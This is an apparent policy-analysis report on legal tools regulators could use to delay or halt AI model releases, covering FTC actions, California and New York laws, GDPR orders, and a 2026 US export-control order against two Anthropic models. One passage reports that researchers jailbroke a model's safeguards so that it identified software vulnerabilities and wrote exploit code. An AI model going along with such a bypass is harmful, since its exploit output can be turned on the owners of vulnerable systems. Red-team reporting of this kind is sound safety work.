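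In September 2024 the FTC accused Rytr, which sells an AI writing service, of helping people write fake product reviews. Some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of them, according to Hogan Lovells' *In rare move FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation*. That December, Rytr accepted an order banning it from offering any service for generating reviews or testimonials. Two Republican commissioners dissented.

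One of the dissenters, Andrew Ferguson, became the agency's chairman in 2025. President Trump dismissed the two Democratic commissioners that March. In its July AI Action Plan, the White House told the FTC to review past orders that burdened AI innovation. On 22 December the agency cancelled the Rytr order, its first such action under the plan (Inside Privacy, *FTC sets aside Rytr final order*).

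The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* explains why the two remaining commissioners thought Rytr had broken no law. The original complaint did not allege that anyone had published a false review, and the tool had legitimate uses, such as writing a first draft for a customer to edit. A supplier can be liable if it knows, or has reason to know, that a particular customer will use its product to deceive people, but the complaint had not shown that this was true of Rytr. Ferguson had written in his dissent that the complaint's theory would also let the agency condemn the makers of pencils and typewriters.

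A lab could use nearly all of this against an unfairness case. Tarn's model has many legitimate uses, and Tarn doesn't know of any customer who is planning an attack. The FTC could answer that it has a test showing how much the model helps with biological weapons, which is better evidence than it had about Rytr. It could add that it makes little sense to wait for the first misuse when that might kill thousands of people. Both answers seem right to me, but this Commission has committed itself to a narrow view of when a toolmaker is responsible, and its lawyers would have to explain why this case differs from Rytr.

 

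The same order says the agency will continue to pursue companies that use AI to break the law or that deceive consumers about what their AI can do. So the FTC is still willing to use its deception power, but unfairness claims based on what third parties might do with a model have become much harder to bring.

### The 2026 investigation

On 30 September 2026 the FTC opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Ruberry (2026), in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, called it the first major US regulatory action since the reports of rogue AI incidents. The investigation began a day after technology leaders signed a self-regulatory accord at the White House. If the companies made specific safety promises to the public in that accord, the FTC could try to enforce them as it does the promises in a privacy policy.

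Two weeks later, the FTC demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic, as Curi (2026) first reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. According to Curi's unnamed source, as relayed in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026), each demand is more than 50 pages long and covers security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials, and the FTC also plans to make senior executives testify.

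The request for marketing materials suggests that the agency is comparing what the labs told customers with what happened internally, which is how a deception case usually begins. The agency is using the demands to gather evidence for a possible lawsuit, and they don't require either lab to stop anything.

Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that FTC Chair Ferguson doubted the sincerity of AI companies that ask for safety regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions so that they can agree to limit development. His distrust of their motives doesn't mean he would be willing to block a flagship launch. Since the Rytr order cites White House policy as a reason for acting, an injunction would probably require the White House to at least tolerate it.

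### California can borrow a violation

California's unfair competition law may be a better way to stop Tarn. It covers any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business act or practice", and a court may issue an injunction against anyone who "engages, has engaged, or proposes to engage" in one. Because the law covers "unlawful" acts, a violation of another law is grounds for a separate case under this one, as the California Supreme Court explained in *Cel-Tech* (1999).

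SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to comply with its framework. If Tarn plans to release its model without the confirmation its framework requires, it proposes to do something unlawful. The attorney general could therefore sue on the third day, when Ines calls, without waiting for the launch.

The judge would only need to compare the framework with Tarn's plans, without deciding whether a score of 27 is dangerous or an attack is likely. She could order the company to wait until the laboratory had finished. Tarn couldn't fix the problem by honestly announcing that it would break the framework, because SB 53 requires the company to follow it.

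Tarn's best reply is that the legislature chose fines for this violation and left out the injunction that SB 1047 would have allowed. Courts sometimes find that a specific law prevents the use of a more general one. In *Loeffler v. Target* (2014), the California Supreme Court refused to let customers use the unfair competition law in a dispute over sales tax, because the tax code had its own detailed procedures.

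The attorney general has the stronger argument. SB 53's penalty clause, in Public.Law's copy, doesn't say that the penalty is the only remedy. Remedies under the unfair competition law add to those in other laws unless a statute expressly provides otherwise. The California Supreme Court has also let plaintiffs base unfair competition claims on statutes that gave them no right to sue. No court has yet ruled on whether such a claim can be based on SB 53.

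The same approach would work against the smaller version of Tarn, which the penalty clause doesn't cover. If it planned to release its model without a release report, it would still be proposing to break the law, and a judge could delay the release until Tarn published one. District attorneys and some city attorneys can also bring these cases, so the attorney general wouldn't be the only one who could decide to sue.

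An injunction could cover work before release if the lab's framework also covered that work. Suppose Tarn had promised to pause training when a model reached a certain score, or to deny its own engineers access to such a model. Breaking that promise would be unlawful under SB 53, even if the model never reached consumers.

### How fast California could move

A California judge can issue a temporary restraining order on about a day's notice and hold a fuller hearing two or three weeks later. If a statute specifically allows the injunction a public authority is seeking, and the authority will probably win, courts presume that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the company. The company can rebut this presumption by showing that it would suffer grave or irreparable harm. A two-month delay would cost Tarn up to $40 million in sales, a serious loss that might still not meet that standard.

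In practice, cases against large companies take longer. In May 2020, California's attorney general and three city attorneys sued Uber and Lyft for treating drivers as contractors, relying on the unfair competition law and a new employment statute. They won a preliminary injunction in August. An appeals court suspended it within days, before it took effect, and upheld it in October. In November, voters exempted the companies from the employment statute, and Uber and Lyft never had to comply with the injunction.

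Tarn could raise its framework's limit from 20 to 30 without a referendum, even on the day the attorney general sued, and the planned release might no longer be unlawful. The attorney general could still argue that the launch was unfair or that Tarn had misled earlier customers, but the judge would face the same hard questions about risk and materiality as in an FTC case.

If Tarn kept its framework and defied the injunction, it would owe up to $6,000 for each intentional violation, and each day of a continuing violation would count separately. Those fines would be trivial compared with $20 million a month in sales. The judge's power to punish contempt would be a much greater threat.

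### New York and repeated illegality

Section 63(12) of New York's Executive Law lets the attorney general seek an injunction against a business that commits "repeated fraudulent or illegal acts" or persistent fraud or illegality. The attorney general must normally give five days' notice. The law defines "repeated" to include conduct that affects more than one person, so one launch with thousands of customers might count as repeated.

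From 1 January 2027, a large developer that breaks its framework will also break the RAISE Act. Under section 1424, in the New York State Senate's text, the Act's duties "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law". Section 63(12) is existing law, so New York's attorney general has a clearer answer than California's to the argument that fines are the only remedy. The legislature kept section 1424, so it probably did not intend to rule out every injunction, although a developer would point out that it removed an injunction clause from the Act in 2026.

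Unlike California's law, section 63(12) doesn't cover a business that only "proposes to engage" in illegal conduct. The business must have already begun to act illegally. The attorney general could probably get Tarn's model withdrawn after launch, but she would need another law to stop the launch.

Section 349 of New York's General Business Law allows an injunction against a company that is "about to engage" in a deceptive practice. Since February 2026, the attorney general has also been able to use it against unfair and abusive practices. Its definition of unfairness closely follows the FTC's, so New York could bring much the same case against Tarn as the FTC could, even if the FTC decided not to.

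| Law | Before the launch? | What the authority must show |
|---|---|---|
| FTC Act, section 13(b) | Yes, if a violation is imminent | Deception or unfairness |
| California unfair competition law | Yes | An unlawful, unfair or fraudulent practice, perhaps including a breach of SB 53 |
| New York General Business Law, section 349 | Yes | Deception, unfairness or abuse |
| New York Executive Law, section 63(12) | No | Repeated or persistent fraud or illegality, perhaps including breaches of the RAISE Act |

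### California's demand to xAI

State officials used these laws in 2026 against Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, but only after its launch. In December 2025, xAI gave all users a tool for generating and editing images. People used it to undress women and children in ordinary photographs. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026) cites an analysis that found more than half of 20,000 images made between Christmas and New Year showed people in minimal clothing, some of whom appeared to be children.

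Bonta announced an investigation in the week of 12 January and sent the letter on the 16th. He demanded that xAI stop creating the images or helping others create them, and that it confirm within five days what it was doing about the problem. He cited the unfair competition law as well as criminal and civil laws on sexual images.

The state acted quickly because the harm was public and plainly illegal, so no scientist had to interpret a test score. But the cease-and-desist letter could not by itself force xAI to stop. If xAI had ignored it, Bonta would have had to sue and persuade a judge. Digital Policy Alert's *California Attorney General investigation into xAI* lists the matter as under investigation from the day of the letter.

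Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily banned Grok, and xAI responded to pressure from several governments by stopping non-paying users from generating or editing images. A group of attorneys general acknowledged that the company's measures appeared to have reduced abusive images, but asked for proof that the measures would last (D.C. Attorney General's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit*).

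Virginia and Oregon decided this wasn't enough and sued on 23 November 2026, about ten months after the first outcry. Virginia claims that charging for the tool "simply made that generation profitable" and that users could get around the limits through a separate app and website, according to *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026). The company, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence, said it had promptly tightened its protections when people misused the tool.

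Both states asked for court orders against further violations. Although the harm was visible to everyone, Virginia built its case on deception, accusing the companies of claiming safeguards they hadn't put in place or enforced. The Oregon Department of Justice's *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok* (2026) similarly accuses them of promoting the products as safe. An order based on those claims could force the companies to fix or drop the image tool. Withdrawing the whole model, which also answers questions and writes code, would be harder to justify.

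### Are these the wrong laws?

Critics can say that Congress and the states wrote these laws to deal with dishonest sellers. A model that might help start an epidemic raises questions about biology and national security that consumer lawyers have little experience with. A developer could add that agencies need clear permission from Congress to decide matters of vast economic importance, as the Supreme Court held in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). The developer might also raise a free-speech defence.

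Congress has punished the FTC for overreach before. In 1978 the agency proposed restrictions on television advertising to children, relying on a much looser idea of unfairness. The Washington Post mocked it as a "national nanny", and in 1980 Congress briefly let its funding lapse and curbed its powers. The letter with the three-part test came out of that dispute. J. Howard Beales, a former director of the agency's consumer protection bureau, describes the history as the "rise, fall, and resurrection of unfairness". That history will make the FTC hesitant to stretch unfairness to cover a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

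Legislators made consumer protection laws general on purpose. According to the FTC's 1980 letter, Congress thought any complete list of unfair practices would soon be out of date or leave loopholes. The frontier AI laws have the same problem, since within about a year labs were training leading models with less compute than the laws' threshold.

The objection is convincing when a lab has made no promise and the only complaint is a small chance of a disaster. A judge would then have to set an acceptable level of catastrophic risk without guidance from the legislature, probably within days. The objection is much weaker when a lab is about to break a specific commitment that state law requires it to keep. Consumer protection lawyers routinely hold companies to their published commitments about privacy, and enforcing a commitment about pathogens would be similar work.

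Congress eventually passed a law on intimate images, the Take It Down Act. Since May 2026, it has required online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and the FTC enforces it. An official worried about Tarn's score of 27 has no comparable federal rule to apply.

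## Data protection orders that delayed training or launches

European data protection authorities don't need to go to court before ordering a company to stop using people's data. Since 2023, such orders, or the prospect of them, have delayed several AI products. The authorities enforce the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers any "processing" of personal data. Collecting posts from a website, storing them and training a model on them all count as processing. The law has no compute threshold and applies even before a model is released.

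### Bans, urgent measures and the Irish High Court

Article 58 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) lets a national authority warn a company that its planned processing would probably break the law. The authority can also impose "a temporary or definitive limitation including a ban on processing", and order the company to erase data or stop sending it outside Europe. A company that defies a ban faces a fine of up to 4% of worldwide annual turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher. The AI Act's maximum fine for ignoring a request to withdraw a model is lower.

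The GDPR also contains a weak form of prior approval. A company must consult the data protection authority before it starts processing personal data if its own assessment finds a high risk to people that it can't reduce. The authority has up to 14 weeks to reply and can ban the processing. But a company that decides it has dealt with the risk doesn't have to consult the authority.

When a company has its European headquarters in one EU country, that country's authority normally takes the lead for the whole EU. For Google, Meta and X, the lead is Ireland's Data Protection Commission. A company with no European base has to deal with every national authority separately.

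Article 66 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) makes an exception for emergencies: any national authority may act at once, but only on its own territory and for at most three months. It can then ask the European Data Protection Board, on which all the national authorities sit, for a binding decision within two weeks. Norway, which applies the GDPR although it is outside the EU, used both steps against Meta's targeted advertising in 2023. It imposed a ban in July and daily fines of 1 million kroner in August, and the Board extended the ban across Europe in October.

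In an emergency, Ireland's data protection authority can use section 134 of the Data Protection Act to ask a High Court judge to suspend, restrict or prohibit processing (Irish Statute Book, *Circumstances in which application may be made to the High Court*). In the most urgent cases, the judge can do so for up to seven working days without hearing the company.

### Four weeks without ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023, ten days after a ChatGPT data breach, the president of Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued an emergency order under Article 58 of the GDPR temporarily barring OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it, and OpenAI responded by blocking Italian users.

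The authority doubted that OpenAI had a legal basis for training on people's data. According to a later account (Garante Privacy, 2024), its other concerns included false statements about people and the lack of any age check on a service meant for users over 13.

Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) records that the full authority ratified the president's order on 8 April. Three days later, the authority offered to suspend the order if OpenAI made certain changes by the end of the month. OpenAI had to explain how it used people's data, let them object to its use in training and ask Italian users their age. *ChatGPT is back in Italy after OpenAI met regulators’ privacy demands* (Chan, 2023) reported the service's return on 28 April. None of the conditions required OpenAI to retrain its models, so the service returned with the same ones.

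The punishment came much later, in November 2024, when the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a public awareness campaign. OpenAI challenged the decision, and the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled it on 18 March 2026. According to PPC Land, the court ruled only on jurisdiction and did not examine whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR. By the time of the fine, OpenAI had put an Irish company in charge of its European users' data.

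Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), published the day after the ruling, sums up the record as "a lot of noise, one fine, zero survivors". That is a harsh but fair description of the fine, but the emergency order took effect in a day and led OpenAI to make changes within a month.

### Google and Meta wait without an order

Google planned to launch its chatbot Bard in the EU in mid-June 2023. The Irish data protection authority said Google had told it of the plan only recently and had not yet shown it an assessment of the risks to people's data. Google postponed the launch until 13 July and improved its explanations and user controls in the meantime. The authority never issued an order, and Bard remained available in the United States and Britain throughout.

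The Irish Data Protection Commission prefers to discuss AI products with companies before the products launch in Europe. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes these discussions as voluntary, but companies are under some pressure to take part because they know the Commission can ban the data processing later.

Meta's pause was longer and came at an earlier stage. The company planned to start training its models on European adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts on 26 June 2024. It put the plan on hold on 14 June after talks with the Irish authority. The authority said at the time that it welcomed Meta's decision to pause, although Euronews (2025) later wrote that the authority had "ordered" the halt.

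Over the following months Meta made it easier for users to object and added technical measures to remove identifying details. In April 2025 it announced that training would begin on 27 May, about a year later than planned, according to the law firm Freshfields (2025). A German consumer association applied for an injunction on 12 May. The Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused it on 23 May, finding that Meta's plan complied with the GDPR and the EU's law on digital markets.

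The Hamburg authority still had its own objections. It started urgent proceedings and wanted to stop Meta from training on Germans' data for at least three more months, according to press reports cited by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). Under Article 66, it could have stopped the training for at most three months without the Board's help. Hamburg decided against acting alone, and Meta began training on the announced date.

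### X goes to court over Grok

X began using its European users' public posts to train xAI's chatbot, Grok, on 7 May 2024. In early August, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) went to the High Court under section 134 of the Data Protection Act 2018. On 8 August, X agreed to suspend its use of the posts it had processed between 7 May and 1 August, according to the DPC's *The DPC welcomes X’s agreement to suspend its processing of personal data* (2024).

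Irish Legal News' *X to suspend use of EU users' data for training AI chatbot* reported that X gave its undertaking voluntarily and that the judge adjourned the case until September. The Irish Times' *High Court dispute between X and data regulator is resolved* (2024) reported that the court struck the case out on 4 September after X made the undertaking permanent, so the judge never had to rule. A promise to a court is firmer than one to a regulator because a company that breaks it risks being in contempt.

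The undertaking covered less than three months of posts. In April 2025 the Irish authority opened a formal inquiry into X's use of European posts to train Grok.

### DeepSeek says the law doesn't apply

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a chatbot that drew millions of downloads within days, according to Garante Privacy (2026). Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked the two companies behind it what data they gathered and where they kept it. They replied that they didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to them. On 30 January the Garante ordered them to immediately stop processing Italian users' data. It is unclear whether the order still applies.

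DeepSeek's app disappeared from the Italian versions of Apple's and Google's app stores a day or so before the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, issued its order. Italians could still run the model on their own computers or use it through another company, because DeepSeek had published the model's weights and the order didn't cover either use.

A company that denies the law applies to it is unlikely to pay a fine either. The Berlin authority tried another approach that June by asking Apple and Google to remove the app from their stores in Germany.

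### Private messages in 2026

The most recent stop came on 4 December 2026, again without an order. Several large technology companies had planned to let users connect AI agents to their email and direct messages, and then to train models on what the agents read. The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026) announced that the companies, which it did not name, had made "clear commitments" not to train on private communications.

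The authority was particularly worried about people who had never agreed to any use of their data. For example, if you email a friend who has connected an agent to her inbox, the agent can read your message, and you have no way of knowing.

In July, Italy fined the company behind the chatbot service Character.AI €158,000 for faults that included weak age checks (reported in Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*).

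| Case | Formal order? | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 2023 | Yes | Service in Italy, after launch | About four weeks |
| Bard, 2023 | No | EU launch | About a month |
| Meta, 2024 | No | Training on European posts, before it began | 11 months |
| Grok, 2024 | No, but an undertaking to a court | Use of posts from 7 May to 1 August, after training had begun | Permanently |
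| DeepSeek, 2025 | Yes | Processing of Italian users' data, after launch | Unclear |
| AI agents, 2026 | No | Training on private messages, before it began | Since 4 December |

Italy issued both formal orders, each after launch. Regulators obtained every stop before a launch or before training by agreement. This probably reflects the balance of power at each stage. A company that has not yet launched loses little by waiting a month, and the regulator is less likely to cause trouble afterwards. The regulator also avoids defending an order in court.

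### Stopping the data before the model exists

The Meta case matters most for stopping a model early, because the Irish authority delayed the use of data for a model that Meta had not yet built. No authority has used California's or New York's frontier AI laws to interrupt training, and it is doubtful whether the AI Act lets the European Commission do so.

The GDPR avoids that doubt because it regulates what a company does with data, including training on it. If Tarn opened an office in Dublin and planned to train on its European customers' conversations, the Irish authority could forbid the training on the first day, even if the model had no name, test results or launch date.

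The authority also doesn't have to predict what the model will be able to do, because the possible violation is in the training plan, which officials can read.

### What the authorities can't reach

The same feature makes the power nearly useless against a dangerous model. Suppose Tarn trains only on text it may lawfully use, and the model scores 27 on the biological weapons test. Its help with pathogens isn't a data protection violation, so an authority would have no grounds for a ban, though it might have grounds to ban a harmless model trained on private messages.

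When authorities weigh a company's interests against those of the people whose data it uses, the Board lets them consider whether the company has guarded against misuse such as deepfakes and phishing. An authority might try to extend this to weapons, but a court would probably see that as an attempt to regulate biosecurity through data protection law, because the balancing test is about harm to the people whose data is used.

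Developers can also leave out the disputed data and carry on. Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, five weeks after it paused its European plans. The largest version took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, nearly four times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. In March 2025 Meta launched its AI assistant in the EU using a model it had not trained on European users' posts. xAI released Grok-2 on 13 August 2024, five days after X agreed in Dublin to suspend its use of European users' posts for training. The authorities protected the posts, but there is little sign that they delayed either company's next model.

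Tarn could bear the loss just as easily. If European conversations made up 2% of its 30 trillion tokens, it could drop them and train on 29.4 trillion. Pretraining compute would fall from 9 × 10^25 operations to 8.8 × 10^25, and customers would probably not notice the difference, except perhaps in some smaller European languages.

Text from the open web would be much harder to leave out, because so much of it contains Europeans' names. An authority that declared all training on such text unlawful could threaten almost every large language model on sale in Europe. The authorities have chosen not to go that far. In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the EDPB accepts that a company may be able to train without people's consent if it has a legitimate interest, needs the data to pursue that interest, and doesn't override the rights of the people concerned.

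A pending change in the law could settle the point in the developers' favour. The Commission's 2025 proposal for a "Digital Omnibus" would have amended the GDPR to say that companies can rely on legitimate interests to train AI. Lawgent's *Douwe Korff om träningsdata till AI och EU-rätten* (2026) presents a paper in which the legal scholar Douwe Korff examines the package critically, using the term "(ab)use" of personal data in his title.

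These orders also have geographic limits. Italy's order blocked ChatGPT for users in Italy, while people elsewhere continued to use it. Even a Europe-wide ban on using Europeans' data would still allow a lab in California to train on data from people outside Europe.

### Models that already contain unlawful data

On 4 September 2024, the day the X case ended, the Irish authority asked the Board for an opinion. It asked, among other things, what should happen to a model after an authority finds that the developer trained it unlawfully.

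Under the Board's answer, adopted that December, national authorities can fine the company, temporarily limit its data processing or order it to erase the unlawful part of the dataset. If that isn't possible, they can order it to erase the whole dataset, the model or both. The remedy has to be proportionate, so an authority should consider how serious the breach was, how much data it involved, what a fix would cost and whether retraining would solve the problem. American regulators have also ordered deletion, but in settlements with much smaller AI developers.

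Suppose 1% of Tarn's training text was private messages that it had no right to use. Tarn would have to repeat most of its training run to remove their influence reliably, so it would probably offer a filter to stop the model from reproducing them. The authority would then have to explain why a filter wasn't enough, which might be difficult with only 1% of the text at issue.

Whether unlawful training affects a model's later use depends largely on whether the model still holds personal data. Language models can memorize passages from their training text, so the European Data Protection Board doesn't accept a developer's word that its model is anonymous. The chance of getting someone's data out of the model, through a deliberate attack or an ordinary question, must be insignificant. If the developer can show that, and running the model involves no other personal data, the GDPR no longer applies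 to the model's operation. The data protection authority can still act against the original training, but the fact that the training was unlawful shouldn't affect later use.

If the model holds personal data, the unlawful training counts against the developer when an authority decides whether the developer may keep using the model. National law can be stricter. The Board cites an Italian rule that bars anyone from using data processed in breach of data protection law.

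Other companies that use the model also have duties. They should check where the data came from and whether an authority or court has found a breach, and after a public finding they could hardly claim not to know. These duties could matter a good deal if Tarn had published the model's weights, because an order to Tarn to erase the model would not remove downloaded copies. A European bank running one of those copies would still have to justify its own use of it.

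## The US export-control order that took two models offline

US export control law depends on who receives a model, whereas European data protection orders depend on what data went into it. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export control law to take two of the most capable models in the world offline within hours. Ten days earlier, the president had signed an order creating a voluntary review of new models.

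### Thirty days, if the developer agrees

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The order (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026) directs several agencies to design a framework for early government access to powerful models. Participating developers give the government access for up to 30 days before they plan to release a model to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the framework covers, using classified tests of how well they can carry out cyberattacks. A rejected draft allowed up to 90 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), and some industry officials had pushed for 14.

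The framework does not let officials block a model if they dislike what they find. The order says nothing in the relevant section authorizes a mandatory licence or permit for new models. But another section preserves each agency's existing legal powers, including the Commerce Department's power over exports.

### From launch to shutdown in three days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive work.

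At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick telling it to obtain a licence before exporting either model anywhere or giving it to any "foreign person", even inside the United States. That evening, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company was disabling both models for all customers.

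| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump signs Executive Order 14409 |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 12 June | Lutnick's letter arrives and Anthropic disables both models |
| 23 June | A customer sues the government |
| 26 June | Commerce allows approved organizations and Anthropic's foreign staff to use Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | Commerce ends the licence requirement for both models |
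| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

### Why Americans lost access too

Under the export rules, a foreign person is roughly anyone who is not a US citizen, permanent resident or refugee. A French engineer on a temporary work visa would count, but one with a green card would not. Companies incorporated abroad also count.

The order took effect immediately. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. A lab can block users by location, but location doesn't establish citizenship. Business customers make the problem harder. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that many companies reach a model through internal tools and automated agents, so a single connection can carry requests from staff of several nationalities.

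The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, warned that a control on the models could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. He thought it would also make it very hard for American labs to hire foreign talent over the longer term. Anthropic's foreign staff waited two weeks before the Commerce Department allowed them to use Mythos 5 again.

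Outside testers also lost access to the models. Britain's AI Security Institute was evaluating them when they went offline, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The order therefore interrupted some of the testing that could have shown whether the models were dangerous.

### What the government was worried about

Lutnick's letter named the type of risk that the regulation requires but apparently gave no facts to show that the risk existed, so two press accounts that seem to disagree about its reasons can both be right. Bloomberg, reprinted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), reported that Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions. Reuters, in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), reported that he cited a risk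 that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models.

The facts came from elsewhere. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, a technique known as a jailbreak. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one.

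David Sacks, the former White House AI chief, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable. By his account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and used export controls only after the company refused. Anthropic said officials had given it only verbal evidence, and that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known. In later tests, it found that less capable models, including some from competitors, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the same exploit.

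Anthropic's comparison is strong evidence that this particular jailbreak added little danger. It doesn't show whether someone could have used a similar technique to reach the more dangerous abilities that Fable 5 shares with Mythos 5. Anthropic said that no tester had found a jailbreak that general, but that someone probably would eventually. The government may have had classified evidence, though it has published none.

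Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the government had based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global (2026)). When a member asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the department. According to Anthropic, that centre's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the order and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, it is hard to see how the centre's work justified withdrawing the model from every foreign user.

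### How Anthropic got its models back

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June, and the two sides then talked almost daily. The company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also refuses harmless coding requests more often.

Mythos 5 came back first. In a letter dated 26 June, Lutnick allowed listed organizations and their foreign employees to use it without a licence, though he could change the list "at any time" (quoted in Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). Four days later he lifted the licence requirement for both models. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security problems, report malicious use to the government and contribute to standards for later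 models (Stanciuc, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*, 2026).

Anthropic's list of commitments is longer. For models that significantly advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, it promised expanded government access before release, staff to work alongside the government's testers and a share of its computing power for government research. Some of this continued earlier cooperation, but after an 18-day dispute the Commerce Department had promises of early access that the executive order had only invited companies to make. The attorneys general of California and Delaware used their leverage over OpenAI's reorganization in a similar way.

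### The "is informed" letter

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets Commerce tell a single company, privately and in writing, that it now needs a licence for a particular activity. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Commerce can send one without consulting the public, and Kessler said it doesn't need the formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments that licence applications usually require.

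According to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls*, the letter relied on two provisions:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, which allows a licence requirement where there is an unacceptable risk of use by, or diversion to, foreign military intelligence.

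An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used the first of these powers. The second concerns military intelligence in a few countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but the letter applied worldwide. The government's best answer is the risk of "diversion", since a customer in Canada, for example, could pass on the model's output. That argument would justify a worldwide ban on almost anything useful, so a court might want some evidence that diversion was likely.

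Four members of the House, two from each party, also questioned the procedure. In a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), they asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process in the 2018 Act before treating the models as an emerging technology. They also asked what Anthropic would have to do to get the requirement lifted. Lutnick's letter explained how to apply for a licence, but an individual export licence is poorly suited to a product with hundreds of millions of users because it normally covers a specific transaction with named recipients.

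### Is using a model an export?

When a customer in Paris sends Fable 5 a question, the model's weights stay on a server and the customer receives only the answer. Whether Anthropic has exported anything depends on what counts as the controlled technology, and Rozenshtein distinguishes three possibilities.

| What Commerce controls | Whom it affects | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Foreign staff who handle them, and data centres abroad | Strongest |
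| Dangerous answers | Foreign users who receive them | Arguable |
| Any use of the running model | All foreign users | Weakest |

A model's weights are the easiest case for export controls because anyone who copies them has the model. Showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as a "deemed export" to that person's home country, so the rules can apply to a lab's own foreign engineers. Some of a model's answers might also qualify as technology, because the regulations cover information necessary to develop or use other controlled items, such as software for cyberattacks. But Lutnick's letter named the two models, not a category of answers.

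For the order to cover ordinary use of a model, the government has to argue that access to the model "releases" its technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls this "a considerable stretch". Commerce said in 2016 that potential access to a technology isn't a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to bring foreign remote access under export law, which Rozenshtein takes as a sign that current law doesn't cover it.

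Commerce could reply that a rival can copy a model's abilities by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers, as Anthropic has accused Chinese labs of doing. But the essay compares this to working back from object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, to the original instructions. That is laborious but possible, and the deemed export rule still excludes object code. I find the comparison persuasive for foreigners inside the United States.

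None of this kept the models online, because Anthropic complied within hours. Lutnick had threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties". Under the 2018 Act, a civil penalty can reach twice the value of the transaction. If Tarn ignored such a letter and sold $10 million of access to foreigners in a month, it could owe $20 million, so defiance could lose money even without a criminal case. An executive who wilfully broke the rules could also face up to 20 years in prison. Under SB 53, by contrast, Tarn could be fined at most $1 million per violation, and its founder would face no personal penalty.

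### A customer goes to court

Legion LegalTech, a California company that makes software for lawyers, sued over the order on 23 June in federal court in Washington. Anthropic didn't sue. Legion had built its product on Anthropic's models, and its developers included Canadians working from Canada. It asked the judge to set the order aside and said it would seek a temporary injunction, describing the harm to its business as "existential".

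Legion LegalTech argues in its complaint that the government exceeded its authority under the 2018 Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It also argues that the models and their answers are "informational materials", which Congress has protected from some emergency economic controls.

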